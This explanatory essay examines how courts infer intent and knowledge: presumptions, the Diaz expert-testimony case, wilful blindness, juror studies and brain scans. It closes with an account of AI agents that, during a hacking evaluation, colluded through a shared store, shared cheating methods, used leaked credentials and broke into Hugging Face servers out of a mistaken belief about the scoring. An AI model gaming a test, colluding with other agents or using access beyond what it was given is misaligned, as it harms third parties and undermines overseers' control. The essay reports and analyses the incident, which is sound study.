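English law reached a similar position in a different way. In *DPP v Smith*, reported in 1961, a driver with stolen goods in his car accelerated away while a policeman clung to the car. The policeman fell into the path of another vehicle and died. Smith said he had not meant to hurt the policeman. The House of Lords, then the highest court, restored his murder conviction and held that his own foresight did not matter as long as he was capable of forming an intention. Jurors only had to ask whether an ordinary, responsible person would have expected serious injury as the natural and probable result.

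Parliament responded with section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, under which jurors need not infer that a defendant intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. They must decide from all the evidence what the defendant actually intended or foresaw. The statute turned the presumption into a permissive inference twelve years before the US Supreme Court decided Sandstrom on constitutional grounds.

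English judges later also limited when jurors may infer intent. In *R v Nedrick* (1986), a man with a grudge against a woman had poured paraffin through her letterbox and lit it, and a child died in the fire. The Court of Appeal replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. It ruled that when a killer had some other aim, jurors should not infer intent to kill or seriously injure unless death or serious injury was virtually certain and he knew it. An American instruction that jurors "may infer" intent from an act's ordinary consequences includes no such threshold.

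Section 8 governs how to prove intention and foresight, but does not state which crimes require them. If Smith's case had changed the definition of murder, so that what an ordinary person would foresee was enough, section 8 would not have changed it back. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some other jurisdictions, faced this problem in *Frankland and Moore v The Queen* (1987), an appeal from the Isle of Man, where section 8 had not been in force. It held that the Lords had misstated the law in Smith's case.

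### A rule about evidence or a new crime

Keren Shapira-Ettinger's article "The Conundrum of Mental States: Substantive Rules and Evidence Combined" appeared in the 2007 *Cardozo Law Review* symposium *George Fletcher's The Grammar of Criminal Law*. Substantive rules and evidence rules are hard to separate because lawmakers can often reach the same result through either. The evidence scholar Ronald Allen gives an example from accident law. Suppose that people are liable for negligence, and that breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of negligence. One can describe the breach as evidence of negligence or, equally, as a separate ground for liability.

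A permissive inference is on the evidence side of this line. In Dan-Cohen's terms it is a decision rule, which helps jurors judge a killing without changing the ban on killing. Shifting the burden of persuasion also leaves the ban alone, but it changes who loses when the evidence is unclear. Jurors who obey a conclusive presumption, however, are applying a different crime. Montana's statute prohibited killing purposely or knowingly, while Sandstrom's jurors may have convicted him of killing by a voluntary act that ordinarily causes death. Unlike Dan-Cohen's hidden rules, which spared people whom the public rule condemned, this one would condemn people whom the public rule did not cover.

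Legislatures can make the same change openly. Teichman (2018) argues that many crimes exist because they are easier to prove than the wrong lawmakers care about. An open bottle of alcohol in a car harms nobody, but it often goes with drunk driving, so Texas punishes it as a minor offence, while drunk driving carries at least 72 hours in jail. American courts rarely strike down such laws because the Constitution limits how a state proves its crimes much more than how it defines them.

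Teichman defends these offences partly because they usually carry lighter penalties, in line with the weaker evidence of wrongdoing. The offences also warn people, so sober drivers who know about the ban can put the bottle in the boot, and those who still keep it beside them are more likely to have been drinking. A conclusive presumption in a jury instruction has neither advantage. The one in Sandstrom's case gave nobody in Montana a new way to stay within the law, and it exposed him to the full sentence for deliberate homicide. Teichman acknowledges a moral problem that both devices share, which is that jurors may have to convict a driver they are certain was sober, or a killer they are certain did not mean to kill.

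*Montana v. Egelhoff* (1996) was a harder case. James Egelhoff had been very drunk at the time of two killings, and state law barred jurors from considering voluntary intoxication when they decided whether he had acted purposely or knowingly. The Supreme Court upheld the law and let his conviction stand by five votes to four, but no majority agreed on what the law did. Four of the five justices who upheld it treated it as a limit on the evidence a jury may consider. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who cast the deciding vote, treated it as a new definition of the crime, under which a drunk killer is guilty if the same conduct by a sober person would have shown purpose or knowledge.

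## Proving knowledge from circumstances: Diaz v. United States

Judges may not order jurors to presume a mental state, so prosecutors have to persuade jurors with facts. In drug-smuggling trials the disputed state is usually knowledge. In August 2020 Delilah Diaz, a US citizen, drove into California from Mexico with just over 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in the car. Federal law makes it a crime to import the drug "knowingly", and Diaz said she did not know it was there. Couriers who don't know what they are carrying are called "blind mules". If the jurors had thought Diaz was merely careless, they would have had to acquit her.

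### The case against Diaz and the case for her

According to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diaz v. United States* (2024), a border officer tried to roll down one of the car's rear windows, felt resistance and heard a crunch. Officers used a density meter, a dog and an X-ray machine to find 56 packages in the door panels and under the carpet of the boot. They put the retail value at $368,550.

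Diaz told officers that the car belonged to her boyfriend. She also said she had seen him "two, three times tops" and didn't know his phone number or where he lived. The officers had found two phones in the car. One was hers, and she said that a friend, whom she would "rather not" identify, had given her the other. She said she couldn't unlock it.

*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Allan, Gunn and colleagues, 2023), the request by Diaz's lawyers for a Supreme Court hearing, gives a fuller version of her story. She had gone to Mexico for the weekend with her daughter, who drove home first, and stayed to see a man called Jessie. He lent her his car to drive home and said he would collect it in a few days.

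Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Diaz could have known so little about her boyfriend because she invented him, or because he was a trafficker posing as her boyfriend and hid his address from her. The second phone is harder to explain innocently, though a frightened person might also refuse to name a friend. The value of the drugs counts against her only if traffickers avoid entrusting such valuable drugs to someone who doesn't know she has them.

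Prosecutors called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent, to testify on that point. He had not worked on the case or interviewed Diaz. When the prosecutor asked whether traffickers entrust large quantities of drugs to unaware drivers, Flood first said "No", then corrected himself and said that "in most circumstances" the driver knows. He explained that an unaware driver might take the drugs anywhere, and that the traffickers would still have to get them back without being noticed.

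Flood accepted that blind mules exist and described three schemes for using them. Traffickers might put drugs somewhere easy to reach in a stranger's car, use a company vehicle that an employee drives across the border, or pick a commuter with a known destination. Diaz was on a one-off trip in someone else's car, with the drugs packed inside its doors. Her lawyers later complained that Flood had said "most" couriers know about the drugs, but had in effect testified that all couriers like her do.

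At trial, the defence said that Diaz had been grieving for her mother and recovering from a back injury when the boyfriend took advantage of her. A car mechanics expert testified that a driver would have had no way to suspect that the car contained drugs. This testimony countered any suggestion that she must have noticed the drugs, but it did not rule out the possibility that someone had told her about them. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison.

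### What an expert may say about a mind

Diaz appealed, arguing that Flood's testimony violated Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. In a criminal case, the rule bars an expert from giving an opinion "about whether the defendant did or did not have" a mental state that is part of the crime or of a defence, and reserves that question for the jury.

Many American courts once stopped witnesses from giving an opinion on any "ultimate issue", meaning a question the jury had to answer to decide the case. Critics thought the ban deprived jurors of useful opinions, which they were always free to disbelieve. The federal rules dropped it in 1975. In 1981, John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan and three other men. At his trial, experts for each side contradicted each other about his sanity, and to widespread surprise the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Congress responded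 by restoring the ban for mental states in criminal cases.

Federal appeals courts disagreed about how far the restored ban went. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, excluded testimony like Flood's, reasoning that telling jurors most couriers know they are carrying drugs amounts to telling them that the defendant knew. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, excluded only explicit opinions about the defendant and upheld Diaz's conviction.

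The U.S. Supreme Court also upheld it, six to three, but applied a different test. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, gave the example of an expert at an arson trial who says that all people in the defendant's position set fires maliciously. That expert breaks the rule without mentioning the defendant, because "all" includes him. An expert who says "most" leaves the jury to decide whether the defendant is an exception.

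Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed, and added that the ruling helps defendants too. A psychiatrist may tell jurors that people with schizophrenia as severe as the defendant's generally don't understand that their violence is wrong. An expert on domestic abuse may explain how victims typically perceive a threat. Diaz's own mechanic had given such evidence, and her lawyers conceded that a stricter reading of the rule would have excluded his testimony. Jackson relied on cross-examination, other rules of evidence and careful jury instructions to prevent misuse. *Addressing Mental States in Expert Witness Testimony* (2025), a summary in a psychiatry journal, welcomed the decision for preserving psychiatrists' role as experts.

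Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, thought the majority's distinction was impossible to defend. Everyone agreed that Flood could not have said that Diaz "most likely knew". Gorsuch saw no real difference between saying that and saying that most people like her know, and he asked what judges would do with an agent who testified that 99% of them know. He also thought prosecutors did not need Flood's testimony, because they could have argued from the value of the drugs, the boyfriend and the phone.

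Gorsuch's objection to the wording is persuasive, since an expert can now convey a forbidden opinion by leaving jurors one final step that any of them can complete. Rothstein, in *Expert Testimony Ruling Expands Evidence Options for Both Sides*, concluded that the rule had become "almost" a nullity because well-advised experts could easily word their testimony to avoid it. Still, the defence could cross-examine Flood, and jurors were free to reject what he said. His testimony therefore differed from the presumption in Sandstrom's case, to which Allan and colleagues had compared it, because the judge there had told jurors what the law presumed.

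### The confession after the verdict

Between her conviction and sentencing, Diaz admitted that the boyfriend had never existed. She also said that she had smuggled drugs into the United States before and had volunteered for this trip. Her admissions confirmed the jury's inference that she knew about the drugs. Courts can seldom check an inference about a mental state so directly.

Diaz had a reason to confess. The minimum sentence was ten years, and according to Allan and colleagues she received seven partly because she had given up the blind-mule story in a statement to the authorities. But she had no obvious need to volunteer earlier crimes just to abandon her defence, which makes the confession more believable.

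One correct verdict does not show how often juries get such cases right. Confessions are also a biased check on verdicts, because a guilty defendant who loses at trial can get a shorter sentence by admitting the truth, while an innocent one has nothing comparable to offer.

### Working the inference with numbers

Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. In an invented example, officers arrest 1,000 couriers, of whom 900 know about the drugs and 100 don't. Of those who know, 60% tell a contradictory story, compared with 10% of those who don't know.

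Officers will then hear 540 contradictory stories from couriers who know and 10 from couriers who don't. If the only other thing jurors learn about a courier is that her story contradicted itself, the probability that she knew is 540 out of 550, or about 98%. Before the interview, the odds that she knew are 9 to 1. A contradictory story is six times as likely from someone who knows, so the odds rise to 54 to 1, which is also about 98%.

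The result depends on both starting figures. Innocent people may contradict themselves because they are frightened or embarrassed, or because somebody lied to them. If 40% of unaware couriers contradict themselves, the probability that this courier knew falls to 93%. It falls much further if only half of all couriers know.

| Invented share of couriers who know | Probability after a contradictory story, if 10% of unaware couriers tell one | Probability if 40% of unaware couriers tell one |
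|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 93% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |

At 60%, a juror should plainly acquit. Flood's "most" could have meant anything from just over half to nearly everyone, and he gave the jury no figures for how innocent people behave when officers question them.

Jurors also can't treat every additional clue as independent evidence of guilt. If Diaz had been afraid of a trafficker, her fear might have explained both why she was vague about her boyfriend and why she didn't name her friend, and counting the two separately would have overstated the evidence against her.

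Nobody knows what share of drug couriers are blind mules, people who don't know they are carrying drugs. Caleb Mason, a former federal prosecutor, examined nearly 10,000 reports of arrests at California border crossings between 2006 and 2010. inewsource (2023) reports that the government had dismissed about 2% of the cases for no obvious reason, and that Mason thought these were likely blind mules. He said "They're rare, but they're real," though he did not think anyone could say how rare without the cartels' accounts.

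The 2% figure could be too high, since prosecutors may have dropped some cases for other reasons. It could also be too low, because it leaves out anyone who was unaware of the drugs but failed to convince prosecutors. Dan Smith, a San Diego defence lawyer, says he has seen at least a hundred blind-mule cases in 32 years, and that many ended in plea deals. A defendant facing a ten-year minimum may be able to get three to five years by pleading guilty, which is tempting even for someone who is innocent.

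Mason also pointed out that unaware drivers don't look nervous, so officers may be less likely to search them. Blind mules could therefore be more common among all couriers than among those officers catch. Even the share among arrested couriers is not quite the right figure for a jury, because defendants who refuse a plea deal and go to trial may differ from the rest.

### Why the group rate is not enough

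Suppose a reliable study found that 98% of arrested couriers know they are carrying drugs. If juries convicted on that figure alone, they would convict all 1,000 couriers in the example, including 20 innocent people. Those 20 could do nothing to avoid conviction, because the rate would be the same whatever they had done or said.

Flood's testimony about couriers in general would have been just as true if Diaz had been innocent. But what Diaz knew probably affected her answers to the officers, which gives jurors a reason to treat those answers as evidence about her in particular. Convicting drivers solely on the rate at which couriers know about the drugs would also weaken the law as a guide to conduct. A driver caught with drugs would go to prison whether or not she had agreed to carry them, so the knowledge requirement would give her no reason to refuse.

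The same rate applied to another woman, arrested in 2021 with about 200 pounds of methamphetamine and fentanyl. She testified that she had left her car and keys at her boyfriend's house in Tijuana during a weekend away and believed he had set her up. The jury acquitted her. inewsource also describes a case in which prosecutors dropped charges against a schoolteacher with more than 90 pounds of drugs in his car. His lawyer said investigators had found a GPS device in the car, which a trafficker could use to find drugs the driver didn't know about.

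An agent's figure may also depend partly on earlier testimony of the same kind. Gorsuch noted that when such testimony helps to convict someone, the conviction becomes another case of a courier who "knew", and the next expert can rely on it. Government agents used to tell juries that all couriers know, until evidence of blind mules forced prosecutors to claim only that most do. Gorsuch said nobody could be certain how many people were in prison because of the earlier claim.

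Ignoring group rates completely would be a mistake, because jurors have to start from some idea of how common blind mules are, and without evidence they will guess. The rate is a reasonable starting point if the case against the defendant rests mainly on what she did and said.

### Manufacturing ignorance

Smugglers can learn what investigators look for. Victoria Carmona was carrying about 42 pounds of cocaine when officers arrested her at the San Ysidro crossing in February 2023. She showed them detailed Facebook messages from a man who had supposedly hired her to carry cash to Mexico, and suggested that his associates had planted the drugs. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California's *Woman Pleads Guilty to Drug Trafficking and Obstruction of Justice* (2023), she later admitted that she and a partner had written the messages. She had prepared a false conversation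 before each of her seven smuggling trips. ICE's *HSI San Diego Investigation Results in Second Person Pleading Guilty* (2024) reports that her then boyfriend, Sergio Martinez, also pleaded guilty.

Fabricated messages like these make genuine ones less convincing, which harms innocent couriers. Justice in Mexico's *The Case of The Blind Mule* describes federal prosecutors becoming more distrustful as more defendants claim they didn't know they were carrying drugs.

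Carmona knew about the drugs and faked evidence that she didn't. A more cautious courier might try to avoid knowing. Suppose a stranger offers a woman $3,000 to drive a car over the border. She thinks it probably contains drugs, so she asks him not to tell her and never looks in the boot. If the law punished only actual knowledge, she would go unpunished, and Holmes's bad man, who cares only about what courts will do to him, would do the same as her.

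### Wilful blindness and the copied fryer

The doctrine of wilful blindness removes that reward by treating some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The leading American definition comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court decision in a civil dispute about deep fryers.

SEB, a French company, had patented a home fryer whose outside stayed cool. Sunbeam, an American company, asked the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design.

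SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. The justices ruled that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew the other companies' sales were infringing. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told Pentalpha about an earlier lawsuit.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that wilful blindness would do instead, and set out two requirements:

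1. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The test demands more than recklessness or negligence. It also requires steps to avoid the truth, which the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge does not. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, and the justices rejected that standard as too loose.

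The majority still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The majority could think of no reason for him not to tell the lawyer about the copying except to prepare "a claim of plausible deniability". His silence was evidence for both parts of the test, since he had little reason to withhold this information unless he suspected what the lawyer might find.

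The woman with the $3,000 job also meets both parts of the test, because she believes the drugs are probably there and has asked the stranger not to tell her. Her case would be harder to decide if she had only failed to look. The majority required "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, but under one of the appeals court decisions it cited, ignorance is deliberate if a person has strong signs of a crime and intentionally fails to investigate them.

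A jury would still have to infer what she believed from circumstances. KPBS reported that US immigration authorities once placed advertisements in Tijuana newspapers warning residents not to accept jobs driving cars across the border. Proof that she had read one would make it harder for her to say she suspected nothing.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented on the ground that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a statute to people who seem equally blameworthy. He doubted that willfully blind people are always as blameworthy as those who know, since a lawyer who avoids finding out whether his client is lying on the stand may be less culpable than one who knowingly presents the lie. Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because jurors can treat attempts to avoid the truth as evidence that someone already knew it.

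Kennedy is right about the ordinary meaning of "know", but his alternative does not cover every case. A juror may be sure that the woman suspected drugs and equally sure that she never found out. On a strict view of knowledge that juror must acquit her, and other couriers will learn to avoid finding out. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Court had never before held that wilful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and that the ruling could reach every federal crime that requires such knowledge. Kennedy objected that the justices had done this without hearing from criminal defence lawyers.

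In Dan-Cohen's terms, the doctrine is partly a conduct rule, because it tells people who strongly suspect a crime that avoiding confirmation will not protect them. It does not cover a driver who has only a slight suspicion or sincerely believes the car contains no drugs. Traffickers can take advantage of this by choosing couriers who suspect nothing. Victor Clark Alfaro, an expert on organised crime in Tijuana, told inewsource that such couriers cost nothing to hire and have nothing to reveal under questioning. A jury that believes such a driver should acquit her, even though the trafficker used her ignorance for his own benefit.

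## Testing jurors and brain scans on guilty states of mind

A courier who is sure there are drugs in her car acts with knowledge, while one who only thinks there might be is usually reckless. The law relies on jurors to tell these states apart. Researchers have tested whether they can by asking ordinary people to classify fictional offenders, and have used brain scanners to see whether the two states differ physically.

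### Sorting stories about John

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, wrote 150 three-sentence stories about a man called John who does something that may cause harm. Each of the thirty plots had five versions, one for each of the *Model Penal Code*'s four grades of culpability and one in which John is blameless. The opening and the harm stayed the same across versions, and only the middle sentence, which described John's state of mind, changed. A total of 1,326 American adults took part online. In the main experiments, each person read one version of every plot.

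In a conference talk, *Psychology, Neuroscience, and the Enduring Mysteries of Mens Rea*, Shen (2020) describes a scenario in which Emily's firework explodes beside Ryan's head and bursts his eardrum. In the knowing and reckless versions, she only wants to scare him, but in the knowing version she is practically certain that he will be hurt, while in the reckless version she realises there is some risk of it. In the blameless version, a gust of wind carries the firework towards him.

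Some participants rated how much John deserved to be punished, from 0 to 9. Even without legal definitions, they gave the highest ratings when he acted purposely, much lower ones when he was negligent and the lowest when he was blameless, in line with the Code. But they punished him about equally whether he acted knowingly or recklessly. The ratings for those two states of mind differed significantly in only six of the thirty plots, and in one of those six the reckless John received the higher rating. Showing participants the Code's definitions, even on screen throughout, made no difference.

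Shen and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise knowledge and recklessness but thought them equally bad. They gave another 201 people the definitions and asked which one fitted each story. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Participants correctly identified purpose 78% of the time, knowledge 50% and recklessness 40%. When John was reckless, they called him "knowing" 42% of the time, slightly more often than they correctly called him reckless. Nine criminal law professors sorted the stories with 84% accuracy, so trained readers could usually tell the difference.

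Mistakes of this kind could change a prison sentence by many years. In Colorado, where one of the researchers was a judge, a knowing killing carried 16 to 48 years in prison at the time, while a reckless one carried two to six years and could end in probation.

Earlier experiments by Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley had been more encouraging, because participants did punish knowledge more than recklessness. But those participants read all the versions of each story together, which made the differences obvious, and jurors have no such comparison to help them.

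The sorting task was also easier than a juror's job in one important way, because the stories stated what John was thinking, whereas no witness testifies that a defendant was "practically certain" of something. But participants had no lawyers to explain the distinction and no fellow jurors to correct them, so these error rates don't show how often juries reach wrong verdicts.

### Rewording the definitions

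Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, tested whether better wording would help, using 1,613 new participants. The original definition of recklessness described someone who "consciously disregards" a risk. This could mislead people into thinking that a knowing offender doesn't consciously disregard a risk, when in fact he goes ahead despite an even greater one. The researchers' new definition required only that the offender be aware of a substantial risk that his conduct would cause the result. They also simplified the definition of negligence.

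| John's state of mind | Correct answers, Shen and colleagues | Most common mistake in that experiment | Correct answers with new definitions, Ginther and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | Knowledge (14%) | 81% |
| Knowledge | 50% | Recklessness (30%) | 53% |
| Recklessness | 40% | Knowledge (42%) | 47% |
| Negligence | 48% | Recklessness (31%) | 63% |
| Blameless | 88% | Negligence (8%) | 78% |

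The new definitions helped most with negligence and only a little with recklessness. They also led more people to find fault with John when he was blameless.

The researchers got a larger improvement by rewriting the stories. When John "realizes it is very likely" that harm will follow but goes ahead anyway, 42% of answers correctly identified him as reckless. When he "realizes there is some risk", 70% did. He is easier to classify as reckless in the second version because he is further from being certain of harm. This gain is less useful to courts because it came from changing what John believed, and a judge can reword an instruction but can't change a defendant's beliefs. The rise from 40% to 47% is a better guide to what clearer instructions might achieve.

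Neither change affected punishment. With the new definitions, people gave the knowing John an average punishment of 4.9 and the reckless John 4.8, compared with 5.7 for the purposeful John and 3.4 for the negligent John. Ginther and colleagues concluded that people can learn to distinguish knowledge from recklessness but typically don't think the difference matters much morally.

These experiments asked about the results of an action, but Diaz's jury had to decide what she knew about an existing fact, the drugs in the car. Ginther, Shen and colleagues studied facts of that kind in *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) and found that people regard recklessness as enough for punishment where legislatures and courts tend to require knowledge. Jurors who understand that a courier merely suspected drugs may therefore still convict her because they think suspicion is bad enough.

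In their 2025 review of this small literature, Creim and Burrow report that people's most common error is choosing a mental state that is too culpable. In one experiment, an employer believed there was a 3% chance a worker would be injured, and 35% of participants still said he had acted intentionally.

The harm itself seems to influence such judgments. The philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care what it does to the environment. If the programme harms the environment, 82% of people say he harmed it intentionally. If it helps, 77% say he did not help it intentionally, although his attitude is the same in both stories. Shen also quotes a study of professional judges, who were also more likely to find intention when the outcome was worse. Some jurors may therefore presume intent from a terrible result even without an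 instruction like the one in Sandstrom's trial.

### Carrying a suitcase in a brain scanner

People so often confuse knowledge with recklessness that the distinction might exist only in legal textbooks. In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) looked for it using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

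Forty people in Virginia lay in a brain scanner and decided whether to carry an imaginary suitcase through a checkpoint. On each trial they saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held valuable items such as documents or microchips. The researchers called these items contraband, but avoided the word in their instructions to avoid putting off law-abiding participants. A participant who agreed to carry a suitcase would get one picked at random. If there was only one, she knew she would be carrying contraband, and if there were five, she knew the chance was 20%. A picture of ten tunnels, some guarded, showed the risk of a search, which ranged from zero to 80%.

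Half of the participants saw the search risk before the suitcases, and the other half saw it afterwards. The order affected their choices. When the search risk was 40%, people who saw it first agreed to carry a suitcase 76% of the time, compared with 91% for people who saw it afterwards. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately.

They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to tell from the scans whether a participant had seen one suitcase or five. They used only the trials in which the participant agreed to carry a suitcase. A scan divides the brain into many small cubes, and with so many measurements and so few people, a program can easily find coincidental patterns. The researchers limited this problem by using elastic-net regression, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero.

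The researchers also tested the classifier on data it had not seen. They divided the data into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, until each part had served as the test. They repeated this procedure forty times. For the group that saw the search risk first, the classifier was right 71% of the time. The researchers then shuffled the labels "knowing" and "reckless" so that there was no real pattern to learn. Only one in 200 of these shuffled versions did as well.

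For the group that saw the suitcases first, the classifier was right only 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. Both groups saw the same pictures, so its success with the other group was probably not due merely to the number of suitcases on the screen. Vilares and colleagues suggest that people may have waited for all the information before working out their risks. This explanation is plausible but untested, and each group had only twenty people.

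Accuracy also depended on how uncertain the reckless participants were. The program distinguished one suitcase from three with almost 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 55% for one against two, which was not significantly better than chance. Believing there is an even chance of contraband is closer to knowledge than believing the chance is one in five, so the method failed on the comparison that a juror would also find hardest.

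Even at 71% accuracy, the program's result would be modest evidence. If the program were equally accurate for both states, a "knowing" result would multiply the odds that someone knew by about 2.4. In the invented example of the 1,000 couriers, a contradictory story multiplied those odds by six.

The scans may also have detected certainty in general rather than anything specific to guilt. *Investigating the Neural Bases of Risky Decision Making Using Multi-Voxel Pattern Analysis* reports that a classifier distinguished certain from risky choices about rewards with 70.3% accuracy in 133 people, using a task with no story about contraband. Vilares and colleagues think their result involves more than certainty, because one of the brain areas that helped identify knowing trials is associated with moral decisions. But they accept that the same pattern of activity might appear in situations unrelated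 to the law.

They argue that their finding matters to the law because it would be unjust to punish knowledge more severely than recklessness if the two states did not really differ. That is true, but the requirement is easy to meet, since being sure of something and being unsure of it presumably differ somewhere in the brain whatever the subject. A difference in the brain also cannot show that one state deserves ten more years in prison. The people who gave John 4.9 and 4.8 might accept the scans and still see no reason to punish him differently.

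### From the scanner to the courtroom

A court would want to know what a defendant was thinking at the time of the crime, but any brain scan would be taken afterward. Vilares and colleagues write that they do not know whether a scan taken even minutes later, let alone years, could reveal that earlier state of mind, even in principle. They suggest that future experiments could test whether pictures of the scene bring the original state back.

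Suppose prosecutors had scanned Diaz before her trial while showing her a photograph of the car. By then she knew it had contained drugs, because officers had found them, and an innocent driver would have learned the same thing on arrest. A pattern indicating certainty could have come from what she knew when she drove to the border or from what she learned there, and even a perfect reading of her present state of mind would not show which.

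The classifier also had only two possible outputs, knowing and reckless. Diaz told officers that she had no idea about the drugs, but no participant in the experiment was in that position, since all of them knew there was at least a 20% chance of contraband. The classifier would have labeled even someone who suspected nothing as either knowing or reckless.

The researchers could train and check the program only because they already knew the right answers. They had decided how many suitcases to show, and assumed that a person who saw one suitcase knew what was in it. Vilares and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption came from how people ordinarily interpret human behaviour, not from the brain data. At a trial, the right answer is in dispute. The researchers also argue that verdicts would lose legitimacy if jurors deferred to a machine, and call it "absurd" to reduce the assessment of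 a defendant's mental state to classifying brain data.

A different approach is to ask the defendant about the past and use a scan to test whether he is lying now. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, tried this when he was accused of defrauding government health insurance programmes. He argued that he had not meant to cheat. He hired a company that offered fMRI lie detection, and its chief executive was prepared to testify that the scans showed Semrau was telling the truth about his intentions. One scan had suggested deception about some of the bills, but the chief executive attributed this to fatigue and scanned him again. The new result was favourable.

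The trial court excluded the evidence, and a jury convicted Semrau of three counts of health care fraud. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion. Laboratory studies had reported encouraging accuracy, but nobody knew the error rate in real cases, where people have far more to lose and may be asked about events from years earlier. The expert also conceded that he could say only that Semrau was truthful overall, not whether he had answered any particular question truthfully. And Semrau had arranged the scans without telling prosecutors, so he risked nothing if the results were unfavorable.

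A better lie detector would have removed some of these objections, but it would still have measured only whether Semrau was being honest during the scan. A man who has persuaded himself over several years that his bills were proper can say so sincerely, whatever he thought when he sent them. Rule 704(b), the rule at issue in Diaz's appeal, would also bar an expert from telling jurors that a scan proved what a defendant intended.

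Scanners therefore still cannot show what a person knew at a particular moment in the past, and jurors have to infer it from conduct and words. The stories about John suggest that access to a defendant's thoughts would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a courier approaching the border had written "there are probably drugs in here" in a diary, much as an AI model writes out its reasoning while it works. Jurors who believed every word would still have to decide whether "probably" amounted to knowledge, and people often got that wrong even when the researchers told them exactly what John was thinking.

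## Reading agents' motives after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents and had kept the reasoning they wrote while they worked. Investigators could therefore look for the agents' motives in this reasoning, which was much like the imaginary courier's diary.

Three outside researchers examined the agents' actions and reasoning over six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages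 and files that the agents sent each other.

### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software using a known weakness. An agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data kept behind the software's defences. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, and to use only the weakness named in its instructions. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve this way. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved.

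On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach. Others replied, and over the next five days about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, mostly to share ways of cheating. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Many stopped abruptly that night, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

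About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### The first explanation

Hugging Face investigated first and had only the intruders' conduct as evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company could tell what the intruders had reached and in what order, but not which model was behind them, and it did not suggest a motive.

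Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and gave a motive for the attack. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and had broken in to get them. The company described the agents as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Fortune (2026) reported the same explanation that day.

OpenAI's account of the agents' motive fits what they did. The agents looked for datasets connected with the test and copied private ones. If a student broke into an examiner's office and photocopied the papers there, most jurors would infer that he wanted the answers. OpenAI may not have relied on conduct alone, since it also had the agents' reasoning, but it did not say how much of that reasoning anyone had read when it gave its account.

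Most of the agents already had the answers, which weakens this inference. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks after the first account, acknowledges that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding their flags. These continued attacks would look pointless to someone who knew only what the agents did.

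### A wrong guess about the scoring

The agents' reasoning explains why they kept going. Some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which says that an agent succeeds only if its flag is correct and it obtained the flag through the intended weakness. They concluded that a scorer, probably another model, would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. An agent that had already seen its flag by cheating called itself "poisoned". It expected the scorer to find where the flag first appeared in the record and disqualify it, even if it later staged a success that looked legitimate.

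The agents had guessed wrong. OpenAI's own version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so they could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks. Nothing they did afterwards, including the attack, raised their scores.

The agents' mistaken belief matters as much as Morissette's belief about the bomb casings did at his trial. An investigator who knew how OpenAI scored the test, but not how the agents thought it was scored, would have struggled to explain why they broke into another company to pass it.

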